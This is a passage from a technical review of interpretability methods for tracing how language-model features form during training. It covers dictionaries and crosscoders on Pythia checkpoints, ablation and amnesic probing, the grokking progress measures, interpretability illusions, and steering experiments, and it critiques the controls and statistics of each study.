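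Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, followed a dictionary through its training on a frozen Pythia-160M and ranked the features by how consistently each fired on a single part of speech. The ranking's correlation with the final ranking was 0.41 after 5% of the dictionary's training and 0.88 at the halfway point. Features therefore take on much of their character well before the dictionary finishes training, and a warm start carries that character into the next dictionary.

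Xu and colleagues tested their method by running it backwards from the final checkpoint and got similar curves. This is good evidence that early features had not used up the dictionary's capacity. But every dictionary in the reversed run also started from the one at the neighbouring checkpoint, so the test can't rule out that this warm start created the continuity between features. Training dictionaries from scratch with new seeds at a few checkpoints would be a better test. Xu and colleagues also say that consistently tracking all the initial features is not feasible.

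Their evidence for gradual formation is less exposed to this problem. For each feature, they took the 25 contexts where it fired most strongly at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint, they then calculated

formation = average similarity among the activations on those contexts − average similarity among random activations

This method needs only the final dictionary. For most features, the curve was smooth. The method can't detect concepts that disappeared before the end of training, because the final dictionary has no features for them.

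### Persistent features in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues trained independent top-k dictionaries on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features across checkpoints by firing pattern on 20,000 tokens, and called a feature persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M, 37 already existed by step 1,000, as did 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M.

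At step 1,000, the firing patterns of the persistent features already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their directions were nearly unrelated to their final directions and kept changing for the rest of training. The correlation is partly a result of the method, because the researchers selected features with stable firing patterns. This selection does not explain the change in directions, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found. Some of that change could still come from differences between seeds, since two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint may give slightly different directions to features that fire on the same tokens.

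They then removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in cross-entropy. They compared the persistent features with two control groups of about the same size. One contained non-persistent "roots" (features whose firing patterns contain those of many other features), matched to the persistent features by layer and breadth category. The other contained "leaves" (features whose firing patterns contain those of no other feature), matched to the persistent features by layer and firing rate.

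| Change to the model | Pythia-160M (95% interval) | Pythia-410M (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove persistent features | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Remove non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Remove leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |
| Give persistent features their step-1,000 directions | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The paper highlights a ratio of about 91 between persistent features and leaves in the smaller model. That ratio is meaningless because the value for leaves, the denominator, can't be distinguished from zero. At the upper end of the interval for leaves, the ratio would be 7.5. In the larger model, where both values are clearly above zero, it is 2.2.

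The comparison with non-persistent roots is the better test of persistence. The gap is a factor of 3.7 in the 410-million-parameter model, where the intervals are far apart, but only 1.6 in the 160-million-parameter model, where they overlap. The order of the two control groups also reverses between the models. The evidence that persistent features play a special role is therefore reasonable in the larger model and weak in the smaller one.

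Even where the effect is real, it may have little to do with recognisable concepts. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 persistent features had no confident interpretation, and many of these fired on broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing those 19 worsened performance by 0.91, compared with 0.001 for the other 32, which included features for discourse markers and word endings.

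Seed variation could also explain the link between persistence and importance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features raised the loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. If dictionaries find important features more reliably, those features will also last through more checkpoints, even in a model that never changes. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their study with other seeds, the number of persistent features changed by at most 12%, and the gap in the larger model appeared every time. But they do not report how many features match between two seeds at the same checkpoint, which is needed to rule this explanation out.

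The same missing control affects their claim that features appear and disappear about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training. The first comparison covers 1,000 steps, and the other five cover an average of 28,400 steps each. If seed differences alone caused the same number of features to fail to match in every comparison, the measured rate per step would still be about 28 times higher at the start.

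### Moving early directions into the final model

For the transplant in the last row of the table, Stecher and colleagues kept the final dictionary but gave each persistent feature the direction it had at step 1,000. This did slightly more damage than removing the features. They conclude that most of the features' importance comes from how their directions were adjusted later.

A simpler explanation is that almost any unrelated direction would do this much damage. If a feature contributes a vector of length 1, removing it leaves an error of length 1. Replacing it with a perpendicular vector of the same length leaves an error of length √2, because the right vector is missing and a wrong one has been added. A control with random directions would show whether the step-1,000 directions are better than chance. The experiment does show that they don't work unmodified in the final model.

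Transplanting the early encoder vectors instead worsened the results by 0.58 and 0.44. So although the firing patterns had largely settled by step 1,000, the early encoder vectors no longer worked well on the final activations.

### How much the small dictionaries matter

Each dictionary was trained on 256,000 activations, in 4,000 steps of 64. For the smaller model, that is about five activations for each of its 49,152 features. Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million tokens.

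Reconstruction was poor in places. In the last layer tracked in the larger model, the dictionary scored 0.33 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than replacing every activation with the average. The table shows removal effects relative to a model already running on these reconstructions, so they may not carry over to the intact model.

The study also leaves out rare features, because it counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens. The stable features in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average.

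The last layer of the smaller model gives a clear example of false deaths. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in that layer fell from 612 to 39, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Ten times more dictionary training barely changed the count. Stecher and colleagues attribute the collapse to the activations, which had shrunk to so few effective dimensions that a top-k dictionary could no longer describe them.

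The collapse also inflates another of their results. They report that the persistent features recruit later ones, based on a rise from 31% to 64% in the share of active features connected to the persistent ones by overlapping firing patterns. About half of that rise came during the collapse, when the number of connected features grew by only 19 but the total number of active features fell by 820. The larger model had no collapse and its share still rose from 23% to 53%, so the trend is probably real.

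Their method for predicting persistence early is promising but not yet practical. A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller model. Four of the 37 features it ranked highest became persistent, which is nine times the rate expected by chance, but the other 33 did not.

### Applying one dictionary to every checkpoint

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided matching in a different way. They used exam questions to train a 512-feature dictionary on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, then applied it unchanged to earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the subject-related features were active in the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. In between, the share fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to 30,000, then rose by 56 points by step 40,000.

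Like a frozen probe, this method shows when the activations begin to fit the final dictionary. A model is unlikely to lose a third of its subject knowledge and regain it within 20,000 steps, so a temporary change in directions seems a better explanation for the dip. He et al. found the same limit with the readout when a dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed on early ones.

Sawmya and colleagues also compared model sizes, after rotating each smaller model's activations to fit those of the largest. The share of active features rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. Some of that increase may be due to differences in how well the rotation worked at each size. When they compared layers, features from the first layers faded in the middle layers and partly returned in the last ones.

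### Features that change layers

A concept can also move to a different layer during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues studied this in a small 12-layer image model in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026). They trained a dictionary for each combination of layer and training epoch, then looked for each feature in the other dictionaries by correlating feature values over the same images. They defined a feature's position as the average of the layers where it was detectable, weighted by how strongly it was detected in each.

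Features moved mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers, by an average of up to about 2.5 layers. The share of features moving towards deeper layers never exceeded about 4%.

A researcher watching only one layer could mistake a feature's move between layers for a death in the old layer or a birth in the new one. The residual stream makes a false death less likely because it carries what earlier layers add into later ones, but the feature's signal can still drop below the matching cut-off. Järve and colleagues did not test several seeds, and language models may behave differently. It is sensible to search the neighbouring layers before reporting a disappearance.

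### When to use separate dictionaries and when to use a crosscoder

A crosscoder is better for following many features through many checkpoints because it needs no matching. He et al. compared a crosscoder with separate dictionaries on the readout of Pythia-160M. The separate dictionaries could reconstruct all 32 checkpoints, but they needed far more active features.

Separate dictionaries are better than a crosscoder for finding out what an early checkpoint contains without influence from later ones. They also suit a model that is still training, since each new checkpoint needs only one new dictionary, whereas a crosscoder has to be refitted. For the same number of features and checkpoints, the two methods have about the same total number of parameters, but separate dictionaries can be trained one at a time on much smaller hardware. The seed control adds at least one more dictionary.

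For a claim about a particular concept, it makes sense to use both a crosscoder and independent dictionaries. The crosscoder can find the feature and suggest when it first appears. Independent dictionaries, trained with several seeds on checkpoints just before and just after that point, can then test whether the earlier checkpoint really lacks the feature.

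## Testing use by removing features

Probes and dictionaries test whether a concept is present at a checkpoint. The most direct way to test whether the model uses it is to remove it from the activations and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this at every checkpoint shows how the model's dependence on the concept changes over training. This is easiest to follow in a small network whose mechanism researchers fully understand.

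### A case where the mechanism is known

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They used 30% of all pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

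The finished network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted version of

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the paper calls key frequencies. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 because every cosine is 1. An answer that is one too low scores −2.0, because its cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97.

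Nanda and colleagues then split the network's output scores into waves of different frequencies and defined two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain, so it is low when the addition circuit can do the task alone. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies, which is high when the network depends on the circuit even for pairs it has trained on.

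| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the ordinary training and test curves are flat, but excluded loss shows that the network is gradually switching from memorised answers to the circuit. The test loss drops only when weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, removes the memorised part, so dating the onset of use by test accuracy would put it thousands of epochs too late. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking as three stages, with weight decay pruning the unused frequencies.

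Both measures require knowing the finished network's key frequencies, so they show progress towards a mechanism that researchers have already found. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. No one has described a language model as completely as this network, so researchers remove a probe's directions or a dictionary's features instead.

### What to put in a feature's place

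Removing a feature means overwriting its value with another one. Suppose a feature is 8 on prompts with a singular subject and 12 on prompts with a plural subject, in equal numbers. On a plural prompt, the three usual choices are:

| Ablation | New value | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole feature, including the part that never varies |
| Mean | 10 | The feature's variation between prompts |
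| Swapped input | 8 | The difference between this prompt and a singular one |

Zero ablation can do a lot of damage even if the model uses the feature only as a constant. Mean ablation avoids this, but the mean may be a value that never occurs, like the 10 here. Swapping in the value from another prompt gives a realistic number, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found single swaps so noisy that they averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

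The size of the change is the indirect effect (IE). For a prompt such as "The octopi", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong, one version is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

IE = m after ablation − m before ablation

If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, m is −1.10. If ablation changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, m rises to −0.29 and the indirect effect is 0.81. A positive value means the feature was helping. McGrath and colleagues call this quantity the total effect and use "indirect effect" for only part of it, so the term's meaning depends on the paper.

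Measuring the effect exactly takes a separate run for each feature, which is expensive with thousands of features and several checkpoints. Integrated gradients estimate all the effects together:

IE ≈ (new value − old value) × average slope of m between the two values

Averaging the slope over several points matters because a feature's effect can level off. Suppose a feature has the value 4 and adds min(value, 1) to the right verb's advantage. Removing the feature lowers that advantage by 1, but the slope at 4 is zero, so an estimate from that point alone would show no effect. At the ten points 0, 0.4, 0.8, …, 3.6, the slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven. The average slope is 0.3, which gives an estimate of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, close to the true effect of 1.

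### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made an early systematic attempt to separate information that a probe can decode from information that the model uses. They studied BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. For a concept with two classes and a probe direction w, removal means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along w:

h without the concept = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

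One removal usually isn't enough, because a new probe can find another direction that still separates the classes. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training linear probes and removing the directions they found until a new probe could do no better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT predicted words, and compared this with how well it did after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

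| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

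In this version, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its word accuracy was about 94% before removal. A probe could identify phrase boundaries well (guessing the most common class gives about 59%), but removing this information did not reduce word accuracy. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. These drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when predicting hidden words.

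The large effects at the top of the table are less reliable. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30 to carry any other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection removes one direction per class, taken from the difference between class averages. LEACE also removes one direction per class, and is proven to leave no linear information about the concept. Each cell gives the drop in word accuracy, in percentage points, first for removing the property and then for removing random directions instead.

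| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 85.4 / 89.5 | 79.5 / 89.3 | 21.2 / 3.9 |
| Mean projection | 14.6 / 0.1 | 28.7 / 0.3 | 7.3 / 0.1 |
| LEACE | 7.3 / 0.4 | 23.2 / 0.1 | 3.9 / 0.2 |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the precise methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, but its effects were much smaller. These methods also changed the properties' order of importance, with detailed part of speech mattering more than grammatical relations.

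Another control gives the model back the labels for the removed property and retrains its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop. In the original experiment, accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

These controls matter more when comparing checkpoints. Repeated probing may remove 50 directions at one checkpoint and 300 at another, so the damage could grow just because more directions were removed. Removing a fixed number of directions avoids this, but still requires a random control at each checkpoint. Barez and colleagues note that amnesic probing assumes the erasure removes only the targeted information. Linear methods can also leave behind information that the model uses nonlinearly.

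### Which grammatical features matter when

Bayazit and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, measured the effects of individual crosscoder features at different points in training. They used the middle layers of three models with about 1 billion parameters. Their main crosscoders each had 16,384 features and covered three checkpoints:

| Model | Tokens seen at the three checkpoints |
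|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3,048 billion |
| BLOOM | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The task was subject–verb agreement. For Pythia and OLMo, the researchers used 3,577 prompts, some with a distracting noun, such as "The granddaughters of every customer". They estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero, using integrated gradients with ten points. They then calculated the Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE), the share of a feature's effect that falls at each checkpoint:

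RelIE at checkpoint t = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

The researchers took the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and labelled them from the texts where they fired most strongly. These are some of the Pythia features:

| Feature fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
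| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relies more on features for particular words and endings. Features for whole grammatical classes become more important later, and continue to do so after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy is already above 90% and has mostly levelled off. The features the model relies on can therefore change even when accuracy barely does.

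The trend has exceptions. Two of the nine features labelled specific to Pythia's last checkpoint fire on line breaks, as do three of the seven for OLMo. The crosscoder may also be missing features that the final Pythia model uses. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions raised the cross-entropy by 0.54 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.03 at 1 billion tokens.

To check their gradient estimates, Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints and removed the top ten features for each task one at a time. They ranked the features by how much more their removal changed the output at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. This ranking's average correlation with RelIE was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, while its average correlation with relative decoder norms was 0.787 and 0.843. The high correlations with RelIE are good evidence that the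 gradient estimates match real ablations for the most important features.

### What the ratio hides

RelIE gives the timing of an effect but not its size, as three invented features show:

| Effects at the three checkpoints | RelIE |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |
| 0.001, 0, 0.001 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |
| 0.11, 0.09, 0.11 | 0.35, 0.29, 0.35 |

The top feature has a thousand times the effect of the one below it, but their scores are identical. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by setting effects below 0.1 to zero, which would exclude the weaker feature. But a cut-off can also make a feature with a nearly constant effect seem to vanish and return. In the last row, it changes the effects to 0.11, 0 and 0.11, and the scores to 0.50, 0 and 0.50.

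The absolute values also hide the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look like one that helps at both. It is best to report the raw effects next to the ratio. The model's margin between the right and wrong verb is also useful to report, because an effect of 0.5 is half of a margin of 1 but only a tenth of a margin of 5.

### Features shared across languages

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether BLOOM's agreement features become shared between languages by comparing the ten most important features for each pair of languages. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared less, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and parentheses.

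The labelled features suggest much of the sharing across languages began earlier. In a separate comparison of the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, five of the six features specific to the earlier checkpoint fired mainly in one language, while all five labelled features specific to the later one fired in several. The paper says that the cross-language features at 6 billion tokens were for punctuation, but its full list also includes a feature for plural nouns in six languages, with a RelIE of 0.83 at that checkpoint.

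A crosscoder gives each feature a single firing pattern for all checkpoints, so it can't show one feature spreading from French to Spanish. The evidence shows only that features with broader firing patterns become more important. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would better test whether single-language features merge.

### Features that take over from one another

Ge and colleagues ran similar experiments with their largest crosscoder for the 160-million-parameter Pythia. For agreement, they paired prompts such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk", and gave each feature the score

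attribution = (value on the original prompt − value on the swapped prompt) × average slope

Here the slope is the slope of the right verb's advantage over the wrong one. The researchers ranked the features by their average score over all checkpoints, then tested the ranking by removing either the top features or all the others. Removing tens of top features was enough to disrupt the model's performance on the task, and keeping only tens was enough to restore it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. The researchers found similarly small sets in two other training runs of the model and in a GPT-2 model.

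The exception was the Mary-and-John task, where removing the top features broke the model's performance but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features distinguishing the two names are only part of what the task needs. Any feature with the same value on both prompts scores zero, even if the model can't do the task without it. Removing features can therefore show that a task needs them, but testing whether they are enough requires keeping only those features. Methods that learn which few components to keep take this second test further.

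The features important for agreement also changed over training. Features for plural nouns became important first. The largest effect then shifted among three other features, one that fires on phrases such as "near the desk" and two that fire at the end of such phrases. One of the last two marked the end more accurately than the other. Ge and colleagues interpret these changes as the model replacing components of a circuit.

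The handover could also appear because the crosscoder split one lasting concept into several features, as may have happened with the features for repeated text. Removing all three features together at each checkpoint would help test this. If their joint effect stayed steady, that would suggest that the same function continued even as the features responsible for it changed.

The ranking favours long-lasting features because it averages each feature's effect over all 32 checkpoints. A feature that matters at only two checkpoints needs an effect 16 times as large at those two to score as high as one that matters equally at all 32. Ranking features separately at each checkpoint would make short-lived ones easier to find.

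### Redundancy and compensation

Removing one feature may have little effect because another does the same job, as with the redundant units in the small French network. To control for this, researchers can remove suspected substitutes together, as Stecher and colleagues did with whole groups of features.

Integrated gradients sometimes expose redundancy because they usually scale all the features down together. Suppose two features, a and b, both equal 1 and contribute min(a + b, 1) to the score. Removing either one alone doesn't change the score. But the score's slope with respect to each feature is 1 at five of the ten points between zero and the real values, so each feature gets an estimated effect of 0.5. A large gap between this estimate and the effect of actually removing one feature is therefore a reason to test for redundancy.

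Removing a feature can also change what later layers do. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. Another attention layer often then contributed more to the top answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower that answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial repair for many single attention heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, even in the last layer, which has no later layers to compensate.

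Measuring the direct effect as well controls for compensation. The direct effect is the change in the output when every later layer keeps its original contribution. The difference between the direct and total effects shows how much the later layers changed the result.

Compensation could badly distort a curve over training. Suppose a feature has a direct effect of 1 at every checkpoint. If later layers don't compensate for its removal at step 10,000 but make up for 70% of the lost effect by step 100,000, the total effect falls from 1 to 0.3. The drop comes from the new backup, but it could be mistaken for the model using the feature less. The direct effect can't replace the total effect, because a component can also act through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers, which work mainly this way, had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

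### Activations outside their normal range

Removing a feature can also make it look more important than it is. Suppose, for the feature that is always 8 or 12, that a later unit disrupts the output whenever the feature falls below 5. The feature never falls that low on real text, but zero ablation sets it to 0 and causes the disruption. The damage is then weak evidence of how the model normally uses the feature.

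*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls routes hidden pathways if they are inactive on natural activations but affect the output after an intervention. An edited activation can also be unnatural but harmless, if the edit moved it only in directions that don't affect the later layers.

The simplest control is to replace a feature's value with one from a real prompt. In the example, changing 12 to 8 never reaches the range that causes problems. But a combination of normal values can still be abnormal, as when a feature for French is off while features for several French words are on. Researchers should also compare whole edited activations with natural ones, and check whether different kinds of ablation give similar results. Distance from natural activations alone can't separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones. *Right Answer,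 Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, no one knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a detection method is hard to validate.

### Directions that only seem to matter

Even a direction that the model does not use can pass an intervention test. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x through three inner units:

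h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit h₁ carries the input x but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on x only through h₃. An intervention along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, meant to change the input from 1 to 3, turns h from (1, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as it would if this direction carried the input to the output.

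Removal is misleading here too. Deleting the same direction turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0. The direction looks necessary only because deleting it moves h₂ away from zero. Deleting h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary. They used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP block that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping the activation along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the block's whole activation increased the preference by 8%.

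The control is to remove the part of the direction that can't reach the output and repeat the test. For an MLP block, this is the part that the block's second matrix turns into zero. The effect then fell from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of it had depended on the disconnected part. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

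In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, describing its inner units with different axes can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one and h₃ part of the illusion.

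A failed check is therefore a reason to doubt the direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is meaningless. The contrast with the whole MLP block is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes within the block. If a direction was found by optimisation at one checkpoint, both checks are worth running there and again at later checkpoints, because the block's second matrix changes during training, which changes the disconnected part.

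## Testing use by steering

Removing a concept tests whether a model depends on it. In steering, a researcher instead adds the concept's direction to the activations and measures whether the output moves towards the concept. Repeating this at every checkpoint shows when in training steering starts to work. Three studies have looked for that point and found different orders of events, largely because they steered in very different ways.

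### How to run a steering test

At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the direction and α is the strength. There are three common ways to find v for a concept such as anger:

- **Probe weights:** train a probe to separate angry texts from calm ones, and use its list of weights.
- **Difference of means:** subtract the average activation on calm texts from the average on angry texts.
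- **First principal component:** pair each angry text with a calm one, subtract their activations, and find the line along which these differences vary most.

Standard principal component analysis can miss the difference that the pairs share, because it first subtracts the average. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which is the difference of means. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component points along (0, 1). Reversing the order of subtraction within half of the pairs prevents this. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to check which direction corresponds to "angry".

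Steering is useful only within a range of strengths. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. Words belonging to the concept peak at higher strengths than other words. Moderate strengths therefore shift the output towards the concept, while very high strengths collapse it onto a few words. The best strength varies between prompts. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory.

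*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that activations get longer from layer to layer, so a steering push of fixed length is relatively weaker in later layers.

A steering test can measure the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, the share of answers that change, or a rating of the text the model writes. The score difference can show effects too small to change any words in the output.

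Any large enough push will disturb a model, so the researcher also pushes along random directions of equal length and calculates

z = (effect of v − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

If random pushes change the margin by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and pushing along the concept's direction changes it by 0.5, then z is 2.5. A stricter control is the difference of means between two random groups of texts. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this control is more likely than a random push to point along the directions in which they vary most.

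### Reading directions and writing directions

The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations can work poorly for steering the model toward that concept. Suppose each activation vector has two entries. The mean vector is (0.5, 0) on texts with the concept and (−0.5, 0) on texts without it, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

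The second entry has the same average in both groups, but it helps a probe cancel noise. When it is high, the first entry is probably high for reasons unrelated to the concept, so the best probe subtracts most of the second entry from the first. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within a group, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which points along (1, −0.9)

This direction is arctan 0.9, or about 42 degrees, from the difference of means. The probe classifies 87% of texts correctly, compared with 69% for a classifier that uses only the first entry.

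What happens when a researcher steers with the probe's direction depends on how later layers combine the two entries. The table gives the change in their result after a push of length 1:

| What later layers compute | Push along the difference of means | Push along the probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| first entry | +1.00 | +0.74 |
| first + second | +1.00 | +0.07 |
| first + 1.5 × second | +1.00 | −0.26 |
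| first − 0.9 × second | +1.00 | +1.35 |

The probe is equally accurate in every row, because its accuracy depends only on the activations. But steering with its weights can work well, do almost nothing or push the output the wrong way. In the last row, the model cancels the noise, and the probe's direction works better for steering.

Steering along the probe's direction also pushes activations out of their normal range sooner than steering along the difference of means. The noise along the probe's direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a push of length 1 is about three standard deviations, compared with one along the difference of means.

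Neuroscientists met the same problem when interpreting classifiers of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed how to convert a classifier's weights into the pattern that the signal produces in the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as

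a = Σw

In the example, Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the difference of means again.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found evidence for this difference in language models. The difference of means between true and false statements classified them about as accurately as logistic probes did, but had more influence on the model's outputs. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced selected results of the steering experiment to within 0.03.

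Probe weights can also be poorly determined. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), logistic probes for truth had a training accuracy of 0.98 to 1.00 whether the limit on the size of their weights was strict, loose or switched off. The paper left these probes out of its main analysis because their direction depended on that limit. When a concept is very easy to read, many directions separate the examples almost perfectly, so accuracy is little help in choosing among them.

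### Steering towards anger in a 7-billion-parameter model

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, steered checkpoints of LLM360's Crystal towards six emotions. They showed each checkpoint pairs of short scenarios, such as one that would make someone happy and one that would make someone sad, and took the first principal component of the differences in its activations as the steering direction. They added this direction with a strength of 40 in the top 10 of the model's 32 layers.

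Before steering, the researchers briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations. Without this tuning, one checkpoint had responded to the insult "You are stupid" with a notice about a band's new album, not a reply that steering could make angrier. ChatGPT then rated the anger in each steered reply on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already write angry text when prompted. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Surprise, disgust and sadness came later, and the results for them were still inconclusive at the end of training. The checkpoints were 15,000 steps apart, or about 7% of training, so the 68% figure is approximate.

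She and colleagues argue that steering requires a concept to be separable along a line as well as present. Their measurements fit this, since the anger direction looked like noise before the 48% point of training and closely matched the activations of the higher layers after the 68% point. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found, across several model families, that concepts whose examples separate clearly are easier to steer.

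Using the same steering strength at every checkpoint is another possible explanation. Suppose the minimum strength that works for anger is 80, 50, 30 and 20 at four successive checkpoints. A researcher who always uses 40 will place the onset at the third checkpoint, while one who always uses 60 will place it at the second.

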